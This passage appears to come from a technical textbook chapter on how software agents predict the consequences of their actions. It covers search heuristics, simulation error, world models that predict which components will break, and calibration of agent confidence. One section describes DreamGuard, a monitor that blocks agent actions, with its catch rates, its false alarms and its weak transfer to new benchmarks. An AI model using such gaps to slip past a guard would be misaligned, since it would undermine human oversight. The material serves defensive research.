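x̄ₐ + √(2 ln N / nₐ)

where x̄ₐ is the average result of action *a* on a scale from 0 to 1, nₐ is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose one action averages 0.6 over 80 tries and another 0.5 over 20. Their scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, so the search tries the second one next, despite its lower average.

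Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, argue that this formula solves the wrong problem. It comes from the theory of slot machines, or "bandits", in which every try costs money, so it makes sense to avoid machines that pay badly. A simulated disaster, however, takes no more computing time than a simulated success. The formula therefore explores actions that look bad too little, and it has no rule for when to stop searching and act. Exploring bad actions too little is especially a problem when estimating harm, because an agent may want to use most of its rollouts to examine how things could go wrong.

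### Small errors add up over many steps

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of predicting 50 steps in a row correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to predict each step correctly about 99.8% of the time.

The figure needs care because some errors matter more than others, and real errors are often not independent. A wrong prediction of a temporary file's name may not matter, while a wrong prediction of which folder is open can make every later prediction wrong. Blum and colleagues tracked six robots for 489 seconds and compared their paths with the simulator's predictions. For all but the shortest predictions, the median error relative to the distance travelled rose steadily as the simulator predicted further ahead. They attributed most of this to a single cause, a 3° misalignment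 between the camera system and the arena, which shifted every prediction in the same direction.

An agent can limit the damage by observing the world often and simulating again each time. The consequence engine discards its old predictions every half second, so its forecast of a collision improves as the robots get closer. This works as long as the robot can still swerve, but a better forecast at step 4 comes too late for an agent that deleted a folder at step 3.

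### Clean runs and rare disasters

If an action causes a disaster with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see what *n* clean runs rule out, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent simulates an action n times without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a disaster, the true rate could still be about 3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a disaster.

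The consequence engine can run about 30 ten-second simulations in half a second, so running 30,000 for a single action would take more than eight minutes. The rule also applies to physical tests. Even if the robot had rescued H in all 30 of 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be one in ten.

Missing a rare outcome in simulation matters when that outcome is bad enough. Suppose an action gains 2 but has a one in 10,000 chance of losing 200,000. The expected loss from that outcome is 20, ten times the gain, yet there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 rollouts will all show gains.

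An agent that knows what the rare event is can force it to happen in simulation. If the risky job runs on one day in 90, the agent can start every simulation on that day and divide the resulting failure rate by 90. This simple form of importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but it doesn't help with events nobody thought to force. More runs also can't reveal a disaster that the simulator cannot produce, because even 30,000 clean runs bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

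### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the action the agent picks is likely to be too high, because the action with the highest score is often one whose random error happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). With three options of equal true value, each estimated with a standard error of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The excess is about 1.5 with ten options and about 2 with 30, the number the consequence engine compares.

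The excess shrinks when one option is better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had led them to understate the optimizer's curse. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, they corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. For values two standard errors apart, they corrected it from 0.05 to 0.21.

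If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the curse does not harm the ranking of the actions, but it does make the best-looking one seem better than it is compared with doing nothing. Suppose ten actions are each truly worth −1, each estimate has a standard error of 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. On average the highest estimate is about +0.5, and there is an 82% chance that at least one action appears better than doing nothing. The more actions an agent considers, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that looks acceptable.

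Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: the agent pulls each estimate toward what it would have expected before simulating. If such actions are typically worth *m*, with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate has a standard error of σ, the corrected value is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (estimate − m)

With m = −1, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the agent keeps only a fifth of the difference between the simulated value and m, so an apparent +0.5 becomes −0.7 and the agent rightly does nothing. The correction depends on realistic values for τ and σ, which come partly from calibration. An easier precaution is to simulate the top-scoring action again with fresh random draws. This removes the effect of lucky draws but not any error in the simulator itself, which the new runs repeat.

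Errors in the model can make a longer search produce worse plans. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, tested planners that sample action sequences, keep those with the lowest predicted cost, sample new ones near them, and repeat. In a task called Wall, using a trained predictor as the simulator, the success rate peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds and had fallen to 35.6% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In the later rounds, the planner was finding plans that looked good only because the predictor was wrong about them.

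Averaging five random predictions for each plan raised success after 30 rounds to 50.8%, but required more computing per round. In another task, PushT, extra rounds did not reduce success, which levelled off. A rule that stopped the search once the predicted cost stalled matched the full search's 85.2% success rate with slightly fewer rounds. On Wall, the same rule ran for 29 rounds on average and succeeded only 36.4% of the time. Using an idealised model of planning, Zhang and colleagues also proved that two situations can have identical predicted costs but different best stopping points, so a rule based only on those costs must stop at the wrong point in at least one of them.

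### When more simulation is not worth the delay

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computing as an action with its own costs and benefits. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make to the decision, minus what the computation costs. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a version for one more unit of work:

mVOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

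Here sₜ is what the agent has worked out after *t* units, V(sₜ) is the expected value of stopping and taking the best action found so far, and κ is the penalty for using another unit, including the delay. The agent continues while the result is positive.

Suppose the server agent can move a folder to the bin, which it knows has a value of 1.8, or compress it, which it currently estimates at 1.5. Another batch of simulations would change the estimate for compressing to either 2.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Without the batch, the agent uses the bin and gets 1.8. With it, the agent compresses the folder if the estimate rises to 2.5 and uses the bin otherwise, for an average of (2.5 + 1.8) / 2 = 2.15. The batch therefore adds 0.35 on average, before accounting for the delay. It is worth running if the delay reduces the value by 0.1, but not if the disk is filling so fast that the delay reduces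 it by 0.5. A batch that could only change the estimate to 1.3 or 1.7 would add nothing, because the agent would use the bin either way.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the idea in a program that plays Othello. The program decisively beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions, although both judged positions the same way. They also showed that looking only one computation ahead is unsound in general.

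Suppose one action succeeds 75% of the time. For another, every success rate was equally likely at first, and the single simulation so far was a success, which puts its estimated rate at 2/3. One more success would raise the estimate only to 3/4, matching the first action, so the one-step rule stops. Two more successes would raise it to 4/5, and the chance of getting both is one half. Planning for two simulations therefore raises the expected success rate of the chosen action by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the one-step rule stops too early if simulations take little compute.

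Hay and colleagues proved limits on how much simulation is worthwhile. Under the best policy, the average number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the value lost by running one simulation. If perfect information would improve the decision by 0.5 and each simulation loses 0.001, the average can't exceed 500. When the choice is between an action with a known success rate and one whose rate is equally likely to take any value, the number of simulations also has a fixed maximum, which is below 250 if each simulation loses 0.001. In other cases, even an ideal agent will occasionally lose more by simulating than the decision was worth, because earlier losses don't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

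This assumes the agent can estimate the gain from more computation. The planner in the Wall task would have overestimated it, because its plans kept improving by its own estimates while actually getting worse. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes measuring the gain for language models by randomly assigning reasoning budgets and recording how often the answers are right. Random assignment matters because a model may reason longer on harder problems, which would make long reasoning look less useful than it is.

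An agent can also learn from results when to stop searching. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to set the search time for programs playing games that continue during the search. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the program could search for one to four frames, at 32 simulations per frame, while a fast reflex policy kept playing. The network's decision took a tiny fraction as long as a search.

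The learned rule outscored the best fixed search time in all three games: 2,370 to 2,149 in Pac-Man, 45.6 to 27.6 in Tetris, and 16.5 to 14.9 in Snake. In Pac-Man it reacted at once when a ghost was near and searched for longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it searched for longer on crowded boards, where a misplaced piece does more damage. Muppidi and colleagues' planner had an exact simulator of each game, so the rule had to weigh the benefit of searching only against the delay, not against the risk that a longer search would exploit errors in the simulator.

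## Learned models that predict the results of software actions

The game-playing programs in the last example had an exact simulator of each game. An agent that changes a company's software rarely has one. Restoring a backup on a spare machine is manageable for one database and one billing program, but a company may run dozens of services, each with its own data. Some effects also happen at a payment processor or an email provider, whose systems the company can't copy. Even with a full copy, running every dependent program's tests after every action would usually take too long.

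The agent can instead use a learned world model, a network trained on records of past executions. Each record holds a situation, an action and the result, and the network learns to predict the result from the situation and the action. Making a prediction takes little compute and changes nothing in the real system. The drawback is that the network can only generalise from its records, whereas a simulator runs the actual programs.

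The training records for these models have to include failed runs. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, given its code, the installed packages, a summary of the data and a time limit. Its training data keeps the failed runs because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where a warning would be most useful to the agent.

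### The reply and the change behind it

Most learned models for language-model agents predict what the agent will see next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the interaction so far and the current action, and produces the environment's next response. The response might be a command's output or the page that loads after a click. It can look normal even when the action has broken something that the response doesn't show.

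*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The installation has 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which are small programs that run automatically when data changes. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee, and both calls return success messages. The employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers the employee's clearance level. That triggers another workflow, which takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. An agent that predicted only the two success messages would not foresee these changes, because the messages don't mention them.

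Gupta and colleagues compared agents that received only the tools' replies with agents that also received a log of every relevant database change. On 50 tasks, the log raised the share completed without violating a constraint from 4% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.1. Hidden changes therefore explain some of the failures but far from all of them. Because the log arrives only after the action, an agent has to predict what it will contain to avoid the damage.

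### Predicting which components will break

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, train a model to predict damage outside the agent's view. Their Software World Model takes a proposed code change and predicts its blast set, the components that the change will break. A component is a repository, service, library or datastore, and it is either working or broken:

B(s, a) = {v : x′(v) ≠ x(v)}

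Here x(v) is the condition of component *v* in state *s*, and x′(v) is its condition after the agent makes change *a*. Su and colleagues use the term "consumer" for a component that depends on the changed part.

The usual way to find affected consumers is dependency tracing. A program extracts a graph from the source code and configuration files that links each component to those it calls, imports or reads from. It then marks every consumer with a path to the changed part, including those that would tolerate the change, such as a billing program that prints a blank when the fax number is missing. Tracing also misses hidden dependencies, which are real links that the program failed to extract. In the synthetic systems that Su and colleagues built, the extracted graph omits 60% of the links where one service reads another's columns and 35% of the links where one service calls another.

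To get training data, the program restores a system to a saved state, applies one change, runs the checks and records what broke. It then restores the same state and tries another change. The changes it tries include the one the agent prefers, a plausible alternative, a risky one, a subtly wrong one and a recovery step.

When several changes start from the same state, any difference in the number of broken components comes from the changes themselves. This avoids the bias in the company's records of dropped columns, which made dropping a column look safer than it was because engineers were cautious. Ordinary agent logs can have a similar bias because they record only one action from each state.

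Each execution takes time, so Su and colleagues also tested ways to choose which changes to run. One method favoured rarely run kinds of change and changes where trained models' predictions differed from each other or from the graph. With 100 records, this method gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy explained below) of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for random choice. With 360 records, agents trained on randomly chosen changes did about as well as those trained on changes chosen by the method.

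The predictor is a small language model with half a billion parameters. Its input is the proposed change, a text description of the graph within two links of that change (up to 30 links in total), and any results from earlier checks of which components work. It lists the components it predicts will break, and its training reward depends on how closely that list matches the result of executing the change.

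### From sampled predictions to a decision

A single prediction is a list of names with no probabilities attached. Su and colleagues therefore sample the model many times and use the share of samples in which a component appears as its break probability:

βᵤ = (number of sampled blast sets that contain *u*) / N

Dependency tracing can only give 0 or 1. A probability lets the agent weigh three options for each consumer. It can leave the consumer alone, migrate it (update it beforehand so that it works with the change), or pay for a check that reveals whether it would break. If *m* is the cost of migrating, *d* the damage from leaving a consumer broken and *k* the cost of a check, the rules are:

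- Without a check, migrate *u* if βᵤ > m / d.
- Check *u* first if k + βᵤ · m < min(m, βᵤ · d).

The left side of the second rule is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of the migration that follows if the check finds a break. The right side is the cost of migrating now or the expected cost of taking the risk, whichever is lower.

In the experiments, the penalty is 0.05 for a migration, 0.25 for a broken service and 0.01 or 0.02 for a check. Migrating is therefore better than doing nothing when the break probability is above 0.2. If the penalty for a check is 0.02, checking is the best option when the break probability is between 0.1 and 0.6.

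Suppose the database agent proposes to drop the fax column and samples 64 blast sets. The components and counts in the table below are invented, and the last three columns give expected losses, with each check counted as a loss of 0.02.

| Component | Samples that include it | Break probability | Leave | Migrate | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 48 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
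| Monthly reports | 16 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Online shop | 2 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The agent migrates billing, checks the monthly reports and leaves the shop alone. The expected loss is about 0.09, compared with 0.15 for migrating everything and 0.26 for migrating nothing.

The rules treat each component separately, but the samples also show which components tend to break together. If the check shows that the reports would break, the agent gives more weight to the samples that match that result. For example, it might keep only the 16 samples in which the reports break. If both samples with a broken shop are among them, the shop's break probability rises to 2/16, or 0.125, which is high enough to justify checking the shop too.

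All of this assumes that every broken component is equally bad. A company would probably want a much higher *d* for its shop than for an internal report, and the rules work just as well with a separate *d* for each component. The blast set records only whether each component is working or broken, so it can't distinguish a four-minute stall from a permanent failure.

### How well the predictions worked

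F1 is twice the number of components correctly predicted to break, divided by the sum of the number predicted to break and the number that broke. It runs from 0 to 1. If three components are predicted to break and three do, but only two are the same, F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. On 90 changes to synthetic systems that were not in the model's training data, the model's average F1 was 0.571, compared with 0.431 for dependency tracing.

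The model also led to better decisions. Su and colleagues scored migration plans by subtracting the penalties above from 1, along with 0.05 for making the change. Over 40 tasks, plans based on 64 samples averaged 0.757, and plans based on tracing averaged 0.685. The difference equals about one fewer broken service in every three or four tasks. When the agent had to choose among alternative changes, the model's choice broke an average of 0.593 more services than the best candidate, while the choice based on tracing broke 1.430 more.

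Learned prediction still lost to simpler methods in some of these tests. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored higher than the language model on both F1 and planning, using features such as the type of change and the number of links. Checking every consumer also worked better, scoring 0.826 when each check deducted 0.01 from the score and 0.780 when it deducted 0.02. These figures imply about 4.6 checks per task, so checking everything would lose its advantage over the learned plan at a deduction of roughly 0.025 per check, half the deduction for a migration. In practice, an integration test may well cost more than half as much as a fix, depending on the company.

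A trial run of the whole system reveals the complete blast set at once. Running one before every change scored 0.823. Running one only when the break probabilities justified it achieved the same score with a fifth of the spending on trials. The model looks more promising for deciding when to test than for replacing tests.

Su and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter coding agent directly on the executed results. On tasks built from real software libraries, the average number of services it left broken fell from 0.387 to 0.309 per task. They adapted two methods that predict the agent's own observations, including the one in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, and with these the averages were 0.360 and 0.351. These results support predicting damage across the system, although the adapted versions were much smaller than the original models. The researchers also did not compare their agent with one given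 ordinary fine-tuning on similar code.

### Dependencies missing from the graph

The model was weakest on failures involving a hidden dependency, which tracing is expected to miss. Its F1 on these was 0.304 in the synthetic systems and 0.198 on real libraries, compared with 0.189 and 0.137 for tracing. Tracing was more accurate than the model on failures along recorded links, so an agent would benefit from using both.

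The model finds some hidden dependencies because the graph often contains weaker evidence of them. For example, the graph may lack the link from the reports program to the fax column but still show that the program's repository depends on the database. In the synthetic test systems, 34.8% of broken consumers were reachable only through missing links.

No amount of training can remove all of the error if the predictor sees only the graph and the proposed change. Imagine 100 companies with identical graphs, each considering the same change, which breaks billing in 40 of them. The predictor has to give the same answer for all 100. Its best answer is 0.4, and its average squared error is then 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Su and colleagues prove the general version:

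E[‖B − f(G, a)‖²] ≥ E[Var(B | G, a)]

Here *f* is any predictor that uses only the extracted graph *G* and the change *a*, and the blast set *B* has a 1 for each component that breaks and a 0 for each that doesn't. The right side is how much the real results vary among systems with the same *G* and *a*. They vary because consumers differ in what they tolerate and because the graph lacks some links.

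A predictor at this limit is still useful. A calibrated estimate of 0.4 for billing is above the threshold of 0.2, so the agent would migrate billing. To get below the limit, a predictor needs information from outside the graph, such as the consumers' code or the results of earlier checks. On the real libraries, giving the model information about how each consumer used the changed function raised its F1 on hidden dependencies from 0.142 to 0.198.

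### Forecasts that execution can check

The Software World Model collects its training data in a separate stage, before the agent starts work. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, make prediction part of the agent's ordinary work. Before each tool call, the coding agent writes three things:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken
- a forecast of whether the check it is about to run will pass or fail, and whether the command will finish without an error
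- a decision to trust the forecast or abstain from relying on it

The call then runs either way, and a program compares the forecast with the result. Training starts with recorded solutions in which each forecast is filled in from what actually happened. The agent then practises on new tasks, learning from the actual outcome of each forecast the program can verify and from whether it solved the task.

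The reward has to discourage the agent from trusting forecasts that are likely to be wrong. The agent earns α for trusting a correct forecast and loses γ for trusting a wrong one. Ge and colleagues set γ = α · q / (1 − q), where *q* is a target accuracy. If a forecast is right with probability *p*, the expected reward for trusting it is p · α − (1 − p) · γ, which is positive only when *p* is above *q*. With a target of 75%, for instance, the agent loses three times as much for trusting a wrong forecast as it earns for trusting a correct one. Abstaining carries a small fixed penalty, so the agent still does better by trusting a forecast when *p* is slightly below *q*.

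In the largest version (32 billion parameters), the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training. The agent solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A version with the same training but no forecasts solved 51.0%. A version that made forecasts but got no step-by-step reward for relying on them solved 54.2%, so both the forecasts and the reward seem to help.

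The agent can also use its forecasts to choose between actions. When it abstains or predicts failure, it writes three alternatives, ranks them and the original action by their forecasts, and runs the best one. This raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's score from 46.2% to 48.6%. The largest agent gained only 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Choosing the action with the best forecast can also favor overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, and the same model writes both the proposals and their forecasts.

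ANTE learns only from results that appear in the agent's workspace. If an edit breaks a service in another repository and no local test covers it, the forecast "all tests pass" counts as correct. The forecast also does not estimate how bad a failure would be, which the agent would need to know before dropping a database column.

### Scoring risk from a predicted state

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, a separate program that examines each proposed action before it runs. The guard predicts the danger of an action without predicting its result in words. It keeps a latent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarises the task so far. It uses this state and the proposed action to predict the next latent state, from which it computes two scores. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other whether the run is heading toward harm.

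The paper's example is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine by itself. During training, the target for the heading-toward-harm score is 1 at a harmful step and gets smaller for earlier steps the further they are from it. At runtime, DreamGuard averages this score over recent steps, so several mildly suspicious actions can together trigger a warning.

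DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate score is above one threshold, and holds it for a more cautious response if the combined score is above a second threshold. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. For example, to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe runs, they would take the highest score from each of 99 safe runs and use the 95th lowest of these as the threshold. This works if future safe runs resemble the 99.

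They trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

SafetyDrift's reported detection and false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% rate was probably a single false alarm. The other rows are better evidence of how well the guard would work in a new setting, and a 29.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Lin and colleagues suggest resetting the thresholds with data from the setting where the guard will run.

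Predicting the next state improved the guard. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and the guard caught a slightly smaller share of unsafe runs. DreamGuard takes an average of 25 milliseconds per decision, while guards that ask a large language model to reason about consequences take several seconds. The tradeoff is that a latent state has no readable meaning, so DreamGuard can stop the agent from dropping the column but can't identify billing as the reason.

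### Language models as simulators, several steps ahead

An agent could also ask a language model to predict the result of an action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models an interaction history and an action, and counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, models that saw three worked examples were right 57% to 66% of the time. On a collection of tool calls they scored 0%, which is unsurprising because a tool might return information the model doesn't have, such as today's weather or a customer's address. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded interactions raised accuracy to 79% on WebShop and 49% on the tool calls.

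To test longer predictions, Li and colleagues let agents complete whole shopping tasks inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions on the real site. On average, 20% of the replayed attempts succeeded, compared with 30% when the agents worked on the real site from the start. In a text-based household game with a limited set of objects and rules, the figures were 59% and 62%. The model seems to predict best where there are few possible results to learn.

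Hidden database changes are much harder to predict. Gupta and colleagues gave models the table structures and some examples, then asked them to list every change that one to five actions would cause. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes on both the predicted and true lists by the number on at least one of them.

| Number of actions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
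| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 16% | 21% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 20% | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 19% | 23% | 20% | 13% |

These models date from late 2025, and none were trained on this installation. They scored low even for one action, so compounding error is only part of the problem. GPT-5.1 and Claude also listed far too few changes, so an agent relying on them would tend to underestimate the side effects of its actions.

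Written instructions can make up for some of the missing experience. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked three models to pick the real next web page from two similar candidates. The models chose correctly 77% to 86% of the time. When asked to plan a whole task, the same models produced a procedure that matched the software's tutorial in only 50% to 65% of cases. When they were given the tutorial, they matched it in 85% to 95%.

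Mei and colleagues then used the predictions to choose actions on 87 desktop computer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% without looking ahead and 31.2% when it predicted the results of its options first. Adding tutorials to the predictions raised this to 38.5%, while tutorials without predictions gave no improvement. Looking further ahead stopped improving success after about two steps without tutorials and three with them.

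A learned model can also become less accurate when the software hasn't changed. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent learning to play a text-based science game. As the agent improved, it reached situations that were rare in the original records. The share of the game's replies that a fixed world model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%, while the share for a model that kept training on the agent's new experience stayed between 84% and 86%. The fixed model also predicted about half of the steps that ended a game, compared with roughly three quarters for the updated model.

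## Measuring how far an agent's confidence can be trusted

A world model may estimate a 0.75 chance that billing will break, and the agent then uses that estimate as if it were correct. How much the agent should rely on it depends on how much evidence supports it and how accurate similar estimates have been.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose one person flips a possibly weighted coin twice and gets one head, while another flips it 1,000 times and gets 500 heads. Both estimate the probability of heads at 0.5, but the first person's estimate could easily be far off. *A Basic Introduction to Planning and Meta-Decision-Making with Uncertain Nondeterministic Actions* (Myers, 1992) uses a similar example to separate the likelihood of an outcome from the confidence in that likelihood. Myers's planning system stores a second-order probability, which is a distribution over the possible values of the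 outcome's probability.

If every degree of bias was equally plausible at the start, two flips leave a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.91 for the probability of heads, and 1,000 flips narrow it to 0.47 to 0.53. The next flip is equally hard to call in both cases. Statisticians call the uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and the uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. The variance of the next result is the sum of the two:

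p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here *p* is the unknown probability of heads and p̄ is its average. The first term on the right measures uncertainty due to chance, and the second measures uncertainty due to ignorance of *p*. More flips can reduce only the second term. After two flips, the total is 0.25, with 0.20 from chance and 0.05 from ignorance. After 1,000 flips, the total is still 0.25, but ignorance contributes only 0.00025.

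Raw frequencies are misleading when there are few trials. If a tool has worked in three calls out of three, its observed success rate is 100%, but three calls are too little evidence to justify deleting something. For an outcome seen *k* times in *m* trials, with *n* possible outcomes, Myers derives the probability estimate (k + 1) / (m + n). With two possible outcomes, success and failure, the tool's estimated success rate is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

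Much of what looks like chance to a software agent is ignorance. Either some program reads the fax column or none does, so a probability of 0.10 that the column is in use describes the agent's knowledge, not a random event. For the 100 companies with identical dependency graphs, more records of the same kind would not improve the forecast, but reading the billing program's code could. Chance and ignorance affect an expected loss in the same way, but only ignorance gives the agent a reason to investigate further before acting.

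### Calibration and its measures

An agent is calibrated if the things it says with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. In an example with invented figures, the server agent has judged 100 folders to be unused, and someone has since checked them all.

| Stated confidence | Folders | Really unused | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
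| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each row:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115

Agents give many different confidence values, so researchers first group them into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins somewhat affects the result.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − Y)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the 95% row, each of the 40 correct judgements adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each of the ten wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.1825. The other rows average 0.22 and 0.25, and the score for the whole table is 0.207. Lower is better. If a judgement is right with probability *p*, its expected score is

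E[(c − Y)²] = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term disappears only when *c* equals *p*, so an agent can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating what it believes.

Confidence can have low calibration error and still not be useful. An agent that gave every folder 72%, the overall frequency, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.202, slightly better than the agent in the table, but its confidence wouldn't help in choosing between folders. A third measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates correct judgements from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The agent in the table scores 0.62, compared with 0.5 for constant confidence.

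The harm from poor calibration depends on the action. Using the values from the first section, an agent that trusts its 95% confidence would calculate an expected value of +1.7 for moving a folder to the bin and −8.1 for deleting it. At the observed accuracy of 80%, the correct expected values are +0.8 and −38.4.

### Recalibration on known cases

Since the agent's 95% means about 80%, a program can simply translate it. Recalibration leaves the agent's judgements alone and changes the numbers attached to them. One common method, Platt scaling, fits two constants, *a* and *b*, to cases whose results are known:

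new confidence = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

The logit of a stated confidence c is the logarithm of c / (1 − c), and σ converts the result back into a probability. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, stated confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% become 55%, 67% and 81%, all close to the observed frequencies. The correction must be tested on different cases from those used to fit a and b, or it will look better than it is.

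Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, tried this on eight recent models doing household tasks in a simulator. They fitted the constants on four fifths of the tasks and tested them on the rest. For forecasts made before a task, calibration errors fell from 14–55% to 7–13%.

The raw score can also come from the model's internal activity instead of a number it states. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a small statistical model that uses this activity at each of a coding agent's actions to predict whether the task will succeed. Platt scaling, again fitted without the test cases, then turns that model's score into a probability.

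Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of cases by confidence, because when *a* is positive, a case that had higher confidence than another before scaling still does afterwards. Yang and colleagues also asked each model whether its last action had made progress. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, recalibration cut the calibration error on these reports from 20% to 0.03% by moving every report into a single bin whose average confidence matched the model's accuracy. This lost little information, because the raw confidence barely distinguished correct reports from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of only 0.53.

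The correction also assumes that the agent's 95% ratings will continue to be right about 80% of the time. On another company's server, with different naming habits, perhaps only half of the folders that the agent rates 95% likely to be unused actually are. The program would still report about 80%, because the agent's rating is still 95%.

Several measurements suggest that the relation between stated confidence and actual success shifts between sets of tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone. On a harder set of tasks, their estimates fell by less than their success rates, so their overestimation grew from 13 to 15 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and from 38 to 41 for the worst. That change is small enough that a correction fitted on the easier set would still have worked fairly well. *Confidence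 Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 88%, and that overconfidence varied between question sets and rose with difficulty. This evidence is indirect because it concerns raw confidence and doesn't show a correction failing. DreamGuard is a closer parallel, since thresholds set on one benchmark gave many more false alarms on others. Conformal methods, which turn past errors into formal bounds, also usually assume that new cases resemble old ones.

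### Disagreement between models

An agent can detect unfamiliar cases by comparing the predictions of several models. Suppose a designer trains three predictors on different samples of the same records. Their predictions will be similar where records are plentiful but will spread out where records are scarce, because each predictor extrapolates differently.

If the three predictors each give billing a 0.5 chance of breaking, they agree. If they give 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the spread suggests that at least two of the estimates are unreliable. The agent can treat that spread as an estimate of its ignorance, which is Var(p) in the coin example.

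Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may share errors. If each of three models is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.8% of cases. If they all make the same errors, they are wrong together in 20% of cases. Models trained on the same records miss the same dependencies, and language models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

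Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to forecast success or failure on 100 difficult software tasks before any work began. All three gave the same forecast for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. When the models were instead told to look for bugs in a finished solution, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared forecasts were right. This reduced the number of shared wrong forecasts from about 76 to 27. An agent that used disagreement between the models as its only warning would have gone ahead on most of the 76.

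### Forecasts before, during and after a task

The same experiment measured how confidence changes over a task. A separate agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, estimated the chance of success at several points. It could read files but not run tests.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
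| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

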